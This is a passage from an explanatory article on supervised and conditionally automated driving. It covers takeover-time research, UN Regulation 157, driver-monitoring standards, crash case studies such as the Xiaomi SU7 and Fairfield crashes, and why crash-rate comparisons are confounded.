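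These drivers were not typical, because the researchers recruited them largely through Tesla groups on social media and Tesla had chosen test users partly by their safety scores. The doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) reproduces the instructions they received. Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told drivers to be ready to act immediately. This makes the driver's responsibility clear, which is one of the tracing condition's two requirements. The other is that the driver knows what kind of error to expect, and the instructions mention only blind corners, crossing intersections and narrow roads.

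### Objections to the theory

Some philosophers reject the theory's starting point. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, and later Daniel Tigard, questioned whether artificial intelligence creates responsibility gaps, or whether such gaps are new or important. One could call the rental driver's case ordinary negligence, either hers for not reading the manual or the company's for not warning her clearly. The Delft group can reply that even if a court can find someone to blame, that addresses only part of the problem, because nobody who understood the danger was in a position to prevent the crash.

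Engineers may object that they cannot measure meaningful human control. The Delft group largely concedes this, saying ideas such as responsibility will always have a qualitative element. The cascade depends on assessors' judgement, and the simulator experiment confirmed only one of its 15 predicted links. Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, because two drivers may brake at the same moment even if only one understands why braking was necessary. One proposition accompanying the thesis is that nobody will ever say a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

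An assessor can still use an imprecise test to find faults, such as the rental driver never having been told about stationary lorries, which the company can then correct. The theory is less useful for certifying that a car is good enough, because it sets no pass mark. Two manufacturers could both claim meaningful human control for cars that differ greatly in safety.

Manufacturers might also use the theory to excuse weak operational control. If designers and regulators can control a car from a distance, a company might argue that it hardly matters whether the driver can react in time. Both of the theory's conditions seem to hold, because the car follows the reasons of the people who planned it and a named engineer understands it.

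The theory should work this way for a driverless taxi, since the passenger has no driving task. But this doesn't excuse the manufacturer of a Level 2 car, which has given the driver the job of catching silent failures. The Delft group says that people must be capable of the tasks they receive, so if the driver can't do that job, the company has to make it easier or stop relying on the driver for it. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds a driver needs, so anyone who applies it to a supervised car still has to measure how quickly drivers can take over.

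## Whether drivers can take back control in time

A car that drives itself only on motorways may ask its driver to take over well before the exit. It may also ask when an obstacle is only a few seconds ahead, or make a mistake and not ask at all. These situations make very different demands on the driver, though people often quote a single figure for how long drivers need.

Take a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, or 33.3 metres per second, towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The driver needs three seconds to start braking, and the car covers 100 metres in that time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another

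33.3² ÷ (2 × 8) = 69 metres,

so the driver needs 169 metres in all. Suppose that the software holds the speed steady until the driver acts.

| Situation | Distance to the lorry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request with 10 seconds' notice | 333 m at the request | Stops 164 m short |
| Request with 5 seconds' notice | 167 m at the request | Hits the lorry at about 24 km/h |
| No request, and the driver expects the car to brake | 50 m when the driver gives up waiting and brakes | Hits the lorry at more than 60 km/h |

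With five seconds' notice, the driver is less than three metres short of the distance needed to stop, but still hits the lorry at 24 kilometres per hour because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If the car issues no takeover request, quick reactions help little, because the driver may have seen the lorry from 300 metres away and the outcome depends on when they stop expecting the car to avoid it.

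### What takeover time measures

Most research on this question measures **takeover time**. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from a request, or from the start of a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many researchers end the measurement when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

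A driver can pass that threshold without understanding the situation. Someone who jerks the wheel when an alarm sounds has completed a takeover by this measure, even if they don't know what is around the car. Hands on the wheel show even less, since a driver can hold the wheel without deciding anything.

An experiment at the University of Leeds shows the difference between acting and understanding. *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, by Louw, Merat and Jamson, reports tests of 16 young drivers in a desktop simulator. In the automated trials, the software drove behind another car for one minute. That car then changed lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead, just as the automation beeped and switched off. Each driver encountered the stationary vehicle after driving manually, after watching the road while the software drove, and after reading aloud from a tablet.

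Nobody crashed, but after automation the drivers started to steer later than in manual driving and then swerved harder, even if they had been watching the road. Louw and colleagues think those who had been reading simply responded to the beep and changed lane. This is an interpretation, because the difference in how hard readers and watchers swerved was not statistically significant. The trials were repetitive, so drivers probably learned what to expect, which would make the real effect of automation larger than the measured one.

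Drivers may not control the car steadily until well after they resume control. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, cite a 2014 simulator study in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to control the car steadily again. They attribute these long times partly to the unpredictable timing of the disengagement.

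### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and test condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

The spread matters more than the average, because the studies asked drivers to do very different things. In one study, where drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds, they braked for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within individual studies to find out what affects drivers' times.

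| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Much time available instead of little | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| A request with sound instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 44 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they do not have to.

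Drivers take longer to resume control when they have a longer time budget, which is the time available before the car reaches the limit of its automation. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies and reported the average takeover time for the most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

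Eriksson and Stanton also ran a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers could take over at their own pace. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to act sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to intervene quickly from the motivation to do so, and people with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust the seat. In a later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) repeats Zhang and colleagues' observation that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers.

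A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers who have little time act fast, and some brake or steer too hard. A carmaker that advertised its customers' quick takeovers might only be showing that its cars alert drivers too late.

Drivers may take over more slowly or more quickly on real roads than in these studies. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, so many had recent practice at taking over. The owner of a reliable car might go weeks between urgent requests. However, only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond less urgently than on a motorway because they cannot get hurt.

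Newer work has not settled how much the alerts shorten takeover time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates them with a 64.7 per cent reduction. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having any request shortens it by 0.58 seconds, a much smaller effect. The reviews also disagree about traffic. The newer one associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were slower when they had to take other vehicles into account. Both effects could be real, since heavy traffic may make a takeover feel more urgent while giving the driver more to check.

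Averages are also a poor guide to crashes, which tend to involve the slowest drivers. Suppose that 100,000 cars each make one request a day and that drivers fail to respond to one request in a thousand. Drivers would miss 100 requests a day, but an experiment with 30 participants would probably not include any of these failures. Researchers also often exclude people who never respond from the average, since they have no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot be used to determine how likely a crash is or how much time would be safe.

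### A warning five seconds before a crash site

An experiment by researchers at the Politecnico di Torino shows that drivers can take over in time and still crash. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested 30 drivers aged 23 to 38 in a Norwegian simulator. Each driver made three motorway trips, taking over with the pedals on one, with a button on the steering wheel on another, and by steering on a third.

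On the last trip, the car was travelling at 110 kilometres per hour when two crashed vehicles came into view round a bend, about 150 metres ahead. Five seconds before it would reach them, the car alerted the driver to take over. Ten drivers faced this emergency with each method.

| Method | Average takeover time | Average shortest time to collision | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 of 10 |
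| Steering | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 of 10 |
| Button | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 of 10 |

Of the 30 drivers, 29 took over within the five seconds, yet four crashed. At least three of the four therefore had authority over the car before the impact but could not use it to avoid the crash.

Two drivers with the same takeover time can be in very different positions, depending on how they take over. From 110 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 58 metres to stop, so the driver has to be braking hard within about three seconds of the request. A driver who takes over with the brake pedal is already slowing the car when the takeover time is recorded. One who takes over by pressing a button after two and a half seconds has not yet slowed down and has half a second left to find the brake.

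Pedals had no clear advantage over the button when the car asked the driver to take over before leaving the motorway. Both took roughly 1.6 seconds, while steering took 2.7. Steering was also slowest when joining a motorway. Karimi and colleagues suggest that drivers have to think more before moving the car sideways because they might hit someone in the next lane.

The participants had advantages a real driver might lack. They had no phones or other tasks, practised the method before each trip, and had already answered several requests by the time the emergency came. With only ten drivers per method, the crash counts are too small for reliable rates. But a real car doesn't have to restrict drivers to one method as the simulator did, and the results are a good reason to let the brake pedal work immediately, whatever else can switch the automation off.

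### The ten-second rule at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. The changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) include a limit of 130 kilometres per hour and provisions for changing lane.

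The regulation calls a takeover request a **transition demand**. It works like this:

1. The car tells the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver has been watching a film on one of the car's screens, UNECE requires the car to suspend it immediately.
2. Within four seconds the demand becomes more insistent and adds something that the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug on the seat belt.
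3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car checks that they are attentive before it switches the automation off.
4. If nobody has responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a **minimum risk manoeuvre**. It turns on its hazard lights and brings itself to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

At 120 kilometres per hour, the car travels 333 metres in the ten seconds and at least another 139 while stopping, or nearly half a kilometre in all. The software has to deal with whatever appears on that stretch. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. If there is a serious fault, the car may start to stop at once instead of waiting the ten seconds.

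The regulation's approach to slow drivers is more sensible than a bare time limit. If a driver needs 15 seconds to take back control, the car will have begun to slow down but will still be steering itself. The remaining danger is that the car may stop in a live motorway lane, where another driver could run into it.

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver was doing. Hua and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which drivers coped with simple road blockages in that time, and a 2017 study which argued that it may be too short for people who have been reading or using a tablet. They think no single time is safe for every situation. A driver who has just woken up needs longer than one who has been listening to the radio, and one study they cite found a 3.38 per cent rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving.

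The first three Level 3 systems on sale differed in what they did when nobody responded.

| System | Top speed at launch | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot (Japan, 2021) | 50 km/h | Honda does not disclose it | Stops, moving to the outermost lane or the hard shoulder if there is one |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (Germany, 2022) | 60 km/h | 10 s | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on and contacts the emergency services |
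| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (Germany, 2024) | 60 km/h | Probably 10 s | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on |

Stopping in the lane is more acceptable in the slow traffic that these systems are designed for than it would be at 130 kilometres per hour. Hua and colleagues found no crash involving the Mercedes or BMW system in American public records up to June 2025. However, only Mercedes offered Level 3 in the United States, and only in two states with tight restrictions, so the lack of recorded crashes is very weak evidence of how safe the handovers are.

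Hardly anyone can now buy a new Level 3 car. Honda leased only 100 Legends with its system before it stopped making the model, and Mercedes and BMW have dropped theirs from their latest flagship cars. China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, a Changan and an Arcfox, in December 2025, but only for trials by designated fleet operators on particular roads. No maker seems to have withdrawn a system because drivers failed to take over in time. A car that must handle every emergency for ten seconds or more is expensive to build, and buyers have not been willing to pay much for a feature that worked mainly in traffic jams.

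### When the car gives no warning

Level 2 drivers are not guaranteed ten seconds to take back control. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of takeover experiments, lists silent failures, in which the system gives no warning, among the factors that significantly affect how long drivers take to respond.

In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

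Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers failed to understand that they had to act. They did not need to find the wheel or look up from a phone. But after the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they expected it to deal with the object, as the woman in the rental car expected hers to stop for the lorry. An eye-tracking camera would have classed them as attentive until impact.

Of the 76 drivers, 55 avoided a crash. With so few drivers, the true crash rate could be anywhere from just under 20 to nearly 40 per cent, and other cars and roads would produce different rates. But it is hard to blame the crashes on carelessness, because the 21 drivers who crashed were doing what owner's manuals tell people to do.

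The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports this. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later in hands-off driving than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most slowed down or moved over before a hazard became urgent. A driver supervising the software has less reason to do this, since the software may be about to do it anyway. In the 2026 Delft experiment, haptic steering helped drivers react faster to a silent failure, which suggests that some of the delay depends on how the driver and the software share control of the steering.

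Drivers also sometimes take control when they don't need to. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, put 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a simulated Level 3 car that had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle on a two-lane street. The software could handle every situation safely, though the participants did not know this, and it never asked them to take over. They intervened in 57 of 276 cases.

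| Oncoming traffic | Interventions |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 92 |
| Close | 15 of 92 |
| Far away | 34 of 92 |

Drivers intervened most often when the oncoming car was far away, and said they doubted whether the system could detect it at that distance. A driver can tell from their own car's behaviour that the system has detected a nearby oncoming car. But when the oncoming car is far away, the driver's car may behave the same way for several seconds whether or not the system has detected it.

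A supervising driver faces this problem all the time. A driver who intervenes early will often override a car that would have coped, which Muslim and colleagues consider a possible risk in itself. If the driver waits until the car has clearly failed, there may be too little distance left to stop. Even these specialists often could not tell whether the car would cope, and an ordinary owner at 120 kilometres per hour has less time to judge.

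### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. The three people in it, all university students, died. Roadworks had closed the lane, and traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway. The car was using Xiaomi's motorway assistance, a Level 2 system. Xiaomi published this sequence from the car's data three days later.

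| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Motorway assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turning the wheel 22 degrees to the left with the brake pedal 31 per cent down |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal 38 per cent down |
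| Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, having last recorded a speed of about 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, well under the 2.72-second average across the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. An experimenter would have recorded this as a fast and successful takeover.

The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning, so it was about 60 to 115 metres away when the warning came. Stopping from 116 kilometres per hour at 8 metres per second squared takes 65 metres, and the car would have covered another 32 during the driver's one-second reaction. No driver could have stopped within 60 metres, even by braking instantly. Full braking would have stopped the car within 115 metres, but the driver pressed the pedal only about a third of the way. The times are in whole seconds, so they alone don't show which distance is closer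 to the actual one.

The steering data also do not show what the driver understood. The driver may have turned left to follow the diversion, or because the barrier startled them. If they had been watching the road closely, the roadworks signs might have prompted them to slow down long before the car gave its warning. The driver had the right to override the car throughout the journey, and used it, but by the time the warning came it may have been too late to regain effective control.

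Xiaomi said the car's separate emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. In September 2025 it recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s for a software update. China's market regulator said that in some extreme situations the driver-assistance system might not recognise a hazard, warn of it or respond to it adequately, which could raise the risk of a crash if the driver did not intervene in time.

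In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to test software properly before sending it to customers' cars. In September it published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, which would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Such monitoring might make a driver notice the roadworks sooner, but it would not bring forward a warning that comes two seconds before the barrier, because that timing depends on how far ahead the car can recognise an obstacle.

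## Whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive and whether crashes fall

Driver monitoring systems can only infer attention from signs that usually accompany it, such as a hand pulling on the wheel or a face turned towards the road. They can therefore miss a driver whose mind has wandered, or warn one who is watching closely but holding the wheel too lightly.

### What the sensors measure

The older method uses the torque sensor that detects overrides, and treats a small pull on the wheel as a sign that somebody is holding it. This is cheap because cars with power steering already have the sensor. But a driver who holds the wheel evenly with both hands may produce no net torque, and a driver reading a message can produce enough with one hand to pass the check. Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive rim, which detects a lighter grip but not where the driver is looking.

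A cabin camera points at the driver's face, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open. It then times how long the driver looks away or keeps their eyes closed.

Euro NCAP, a European body that rates the safety of new cars for buyers, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a driver who glances down at a phone in their lap. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring in manual and assisted driving. The states in this table account for 21 of those points.

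| Driver's state | Definition | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looks away for 3 to 4 seconds | Warning, and earlier collision warning or braking |
| Repeated short glances, including at a phone | Looks away for 10 seconds in any 30 | The same |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | More urgent warning, and more sensitive safety systems or assisted driving |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | The same |
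| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | The car slows to a stop or to below 10 km/h |

The other four points are for detecting and responding to drowsiness, alcohol or drugs. When a driver is distracted, the collision warning or emergency braking must act at least 0.2 seconds sooner than usual. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels six metres in that time. Acting sooner may help more than another reminder, because it does not depend on the driver's response.

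These limits are stricter than those in Regulation 171, which allows five seconds before the first warning. The warnings would still come too late for the drifting car in the earlier example, which reached the barrier in three seconds. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds out of every eight would not trigger either distraction timer, since no glance lasts three seconds and the total never exceeds eight seconds in 30. Stricter timers would catch this driver, but they would also go off more often when drivers check their mirrors, and people learn to ignore constant warnings.

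Dark glasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel can block the camera's view. Euro NCAP accepts this as long as the car alerts the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. Some owners also defeat the monitoring on purpose.

Neither torque sensors nor cameras can detect misplaced trust, like that of the test-track drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

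### Warnings, stops and lockouts

If a driver ignores its warnings, a car can stop, or it can lock the driver out of assistance for a while. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence that the company compiled for European approval, describes warnings that escalate to a demand to take over immediately and then a controlled slowdown to a stop. Stopping deals with the immediate emergency, and a lockout gives the driver a reason to behave better next time. The drawback of a lockout is that a driver who keeps nodding off then has to steer by hand.

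In Europe, the Dutch regulator RDW approved an update on 16 November 2026 that made Tesla's driver monitoring stricter. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* explains that a driver who looks away during a manoeuvre may now get a full violation at once. This makes sense, since a driver has less time to correct a mistake while the car is changing lanes. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that RDW announced further measures against improper use but did not say what they were.

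Tesla asked for an exemption to let the software start manoeuvres even when the monitoring had just classed the driver as disengaged. In support, it reported that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a monitoring warning. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers were attentive. But 2.5 per cent is nearly 13 million lane changes, and the other 97.5 per cent include any in which the monitoring failed to detect an inattentive driver.

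UA.News reports that Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders in the United States. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, Elon Musk said it depended on the surrounding traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in nearly every state. Similar cars therefore run under stricter monitoring in one market than in another. Comparing their crash records could help show the effect of stricter monitoring, if researchers could account for differences in roads, drivers and software.

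### Do drivers stay vigilant?

The best-known evidence that drivers stay attentive comes from a 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They recorded 21 Teslas over about 323,000 miles. Drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, for 35 per cent of that distance. The researchers examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot disengaged, to see how drivers dealt with tricky situations. They concluded that drivers kept a fairly high degree of "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed such situations and recovered from them.

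The main weakness is that the analysis starts from disengagements. If a driver missed an error that had no consequences, Autopilot may have stayed on, and the sample would not include the error. The drivers were also early buyers who knew that cameras were recording them. Autopilot in those years needed frequent correction, which may have kept them alert. Under the critics' theory, drivers should be most vigilant in such a car.

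Alberto Morando and others used data from the same MIT project in 2021 but measured where drivers looked. They studied 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, 22 per cent of glances downwards or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 per cent in manual driving.

Both findings can be true. Drivers may look away for longer on a stretch they consider easy, then look up before a junction where the car has failed in the past. This protects them from the errors they expect, but not if the car fails without warning on the easy stretch.

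Ian Reagan and colleagues at the insurer-funded IIHS, working with MIT, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo that could steer and control its speed, and the others had a Range Rover that controlled only its speed. When using the assistance, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely at the end of the study as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

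In a later IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles, and about half the time the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers learned to respond to the reminders without learning to supervise the car. They responded quickly, so fewer reminders escalated after the first week, but they spent a growing share of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

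These samples are small, and the volunteers drove borrowed cars. Four weeks is also much shorter than the months of ownership that most worry critics. Neither study measured crashes. Still, IIHS observed the same people as they gained experience, so its evidence of decline is more convincing than a one-time observation of experienced owners.

Tesla's newer figures seem to contradict it. The company reports that drivers using Full Self-Driving on motorways had 67 per cent fewer "fatigue events" than those driving Teslas manually with active safety features such as emergency braking. However, it did not control for the time of day. If owners use the system for their morning commute and drive manually late at night, the assisted drivers will be less tired for reasons unrelated to the software.

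Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that driver monitoring can fail. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which monitors the driver with a cabin camera. The cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Shepardson reports for Reuters that three people died and neither Ford driver tried to brake. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes and recommended monitoring that better detects distraction.

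The NTSB included the driver's alcohol impairment in the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash. A drunk driver might have hit the stopped cars even without automation. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved around the same cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

### The videos of sleeping drivers

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to have stopped supervising their moving cars. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the drivers as asleep or otherwise distracted, while *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Krishnamoorthi, 2026) says that all 43 videos appear to show people asleep. Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026. Popa also mentions 13 citations that drivers received in California, and quotes an owner who sleeps while the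 system is running: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

The videos cannot show how common this is, because people rarely post footage of attentive driving. They also do not always show which system was on, a point Carscoops makes about a similar clip from California in which both people in the front of a Model 3 seemed to be asleep. A car that stays in its lane for long with a sleeping driver is almost certainly steering itself, but it may be running Autopilot or an old version of Full Self-Driving with weaker monitoring. Some clips could also be staged. If even a few are genuine and recent, though, the monitoring has failed at one of its easiest tasks, because closed eyes are much easier to detect than a wandering mind.

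Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary on 9 September 2026. He asked whether the videos pointed to a systemic problem, how well the cabin camera works when its view is blocked, and what findings would lead NHTSA to seek a recall. He requested an answer by 30 September.

He also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly shows to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Someone who is about to fall asleep is probably safer for the next minute in a car that steers itself. Euro NCAP accepts this logic and lets manufacturers use assisted driving as a response to sleep, but it also requires an urgent warning and gives points for stopping the car if the driver remains unresponsive. Tesla's message may instead encourage tired drivers to continue a journey they would otherwise have cut short, using a system that requires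 them to stay awake.

### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked patrol car. Officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones after a fatal crash an hour earlier. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that two officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way. Two more inside it were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver had minor injuries. Investigators said he was not drunk.

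The driver told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but whether the system was on is less certain than many headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that CBS first reported the system's status as undetermined and later reported that investigators described the car as operating in that mode, while NBC Bay Area said the status remained unknown. But CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* attributes the claim to what the driver told investigators, so it is not independent confirmation. Digital Trends also reports that investigators had not confirmed it independently, and that the car's data logs could show whether the system was on.

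The driver had a motive to blame the car, although he also admitted to sleeping, which counts against him. According to EconoTimes, a highway patrol spokesman said the brakes seem to have come on one or two seconds before impact. At 65 miles per hour, the car would then have been between 25 and 50 metres away, depending on how hard it braked. The braking could have come from the driver, if he had just woken up, from the assistance system or from separate emergency braking.

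If the system was on, it failed to respond in time to a marked closure, and its monitoring did not stop a sleeping driver from reaching the closure. If it was off, this was an ordinary crash caused by a driver falling asleep, and we can learn little from it about supervised automation. By 16 October, prosecutors had filed no charges and the investigation was still open.

### Why crash rates are hard to compare

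A count of such crashes cannot show whether supervised automation makes driving safer, because it leaves out the crashes that the software prevents. Researchers need to compare crash rates instead, but a fair comparison is difficult. Software that is 20 per cent more dangerous than manual driving on every kind of road could still have a lower overall crash rate if people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare.

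| | Motorway miles | Crashes per million | City miles | Crashes per million | Overall rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20 million | 0.5 | 80 million | 2.5 | 2.10 |
| Software | 80 million | 0.6 | 20 million | 3.0 | 1.08 |

The software's overall crash rate is about half the manual rate, even though its rate is higher on both kinds of road. This is an example of **confounding**, in which a third factor, here the type of road, affects both when people use the software and how often they crash.

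Differences between drivers can distort the result in the same way. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, reworked Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures, which showed 43 per cent fewer crashes than in Teslas driven with active safety features alone. After he allowed for the type of road, the difference shrank to 10 per cent. After he also allowed for drivers' ages, the crash rate was 11 per cent higher with Autopilot. His analysis shows that the original figure could not support a claim that Autopilot was safer, but it does not prove that Autopilot was more dangerous, because he estimated the mix of roads and ages from other data.

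### Tesla's figures

Tesla now separates its figures by type of road, which deals with the simplest form of the problem. Its dashboard compares major collisions under Full Self-Driving in North America with those in manually driven Teslas. Tesla gives collisions in which airbags deploy as an example of major ones.

| Road | Compared with manual driving with active safety | Compared with manual driving without it |
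|---|---|---|
| Main through roads | 69% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Urban connecting roads | 50% fewer | 74% fewer |
| Local streets | 40% fewer | 71% fewer |

The left column is the fairer comparison, since manually driven cars can have emergency braking too. On main through roads, Full Self-Driving had 31 per cent of the collision rate of manual cars with active safety and 10 per cent of the rate of those without. Manually driven Teslas with active safety therefore had major collisions at only about a third of the rate of those without it (0.10 ÷ 0.31).

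The equipment probably does not explain all of that difference. In the American partnership study, emergency braking prevented about half of rear-end crashes, and many serious crashes are of other kinds. Teslas without active safety may be older, or may belong to drivers who tend to turn safety features off. If so, vehicle age and driving style inflate the largest reductions in the table.

Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, lighting or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations, not proof of cause. Overrides add to this problem because a driver who dislikes how the car handles roadworks will take over before reaching them, and those difficult miles then count as manual driving. This improves the software's record and worsens the manual one, even if nobody's driving changes.

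Measured crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. A low-speed rear-end collision may lead to an insurance claim without setting off an airbag. If software often brakes for no reason and other cars run gently into the back of the vehicle, the increase will appear in insurance claims before it appears in airbag deployments. Researchers also have to decide how to classify a crash that happens a few seconds after the driver takes over. If they count it as manual driving, the software's record will omit some of its worst mistakes.

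The European data are thinner. Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of testing by its engineering fleet in eight countries, with no collisions "due to" the system's performance. When an event has not occurred in a given number of trials, a common rule puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by that number. Here this gives

3 ÷ 0.793 = 3.8 collisions per million miles.

American police record about two crashes per million miles, so even zero crashes over this distance could not rule out a much higher rate. The drivers were also testers, whose job is to supervise.

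RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the regulator's experts independently checked Tesla's statistics and carried out more than 1,000 test runs. But RDW compared recent Teslas without the system to test vehicles that had it, so the comparison may have been between ordinary owners and professional drivers. RDW now describes the system as "at least as safe as" other driver assistance, after earlier saying it was safer. It requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. By late November it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

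### What insurers and independent researchers found

In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims and police-reported crashes to compare Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than emergency braking and similar features already do. Nissans with the system did crash less often, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible.

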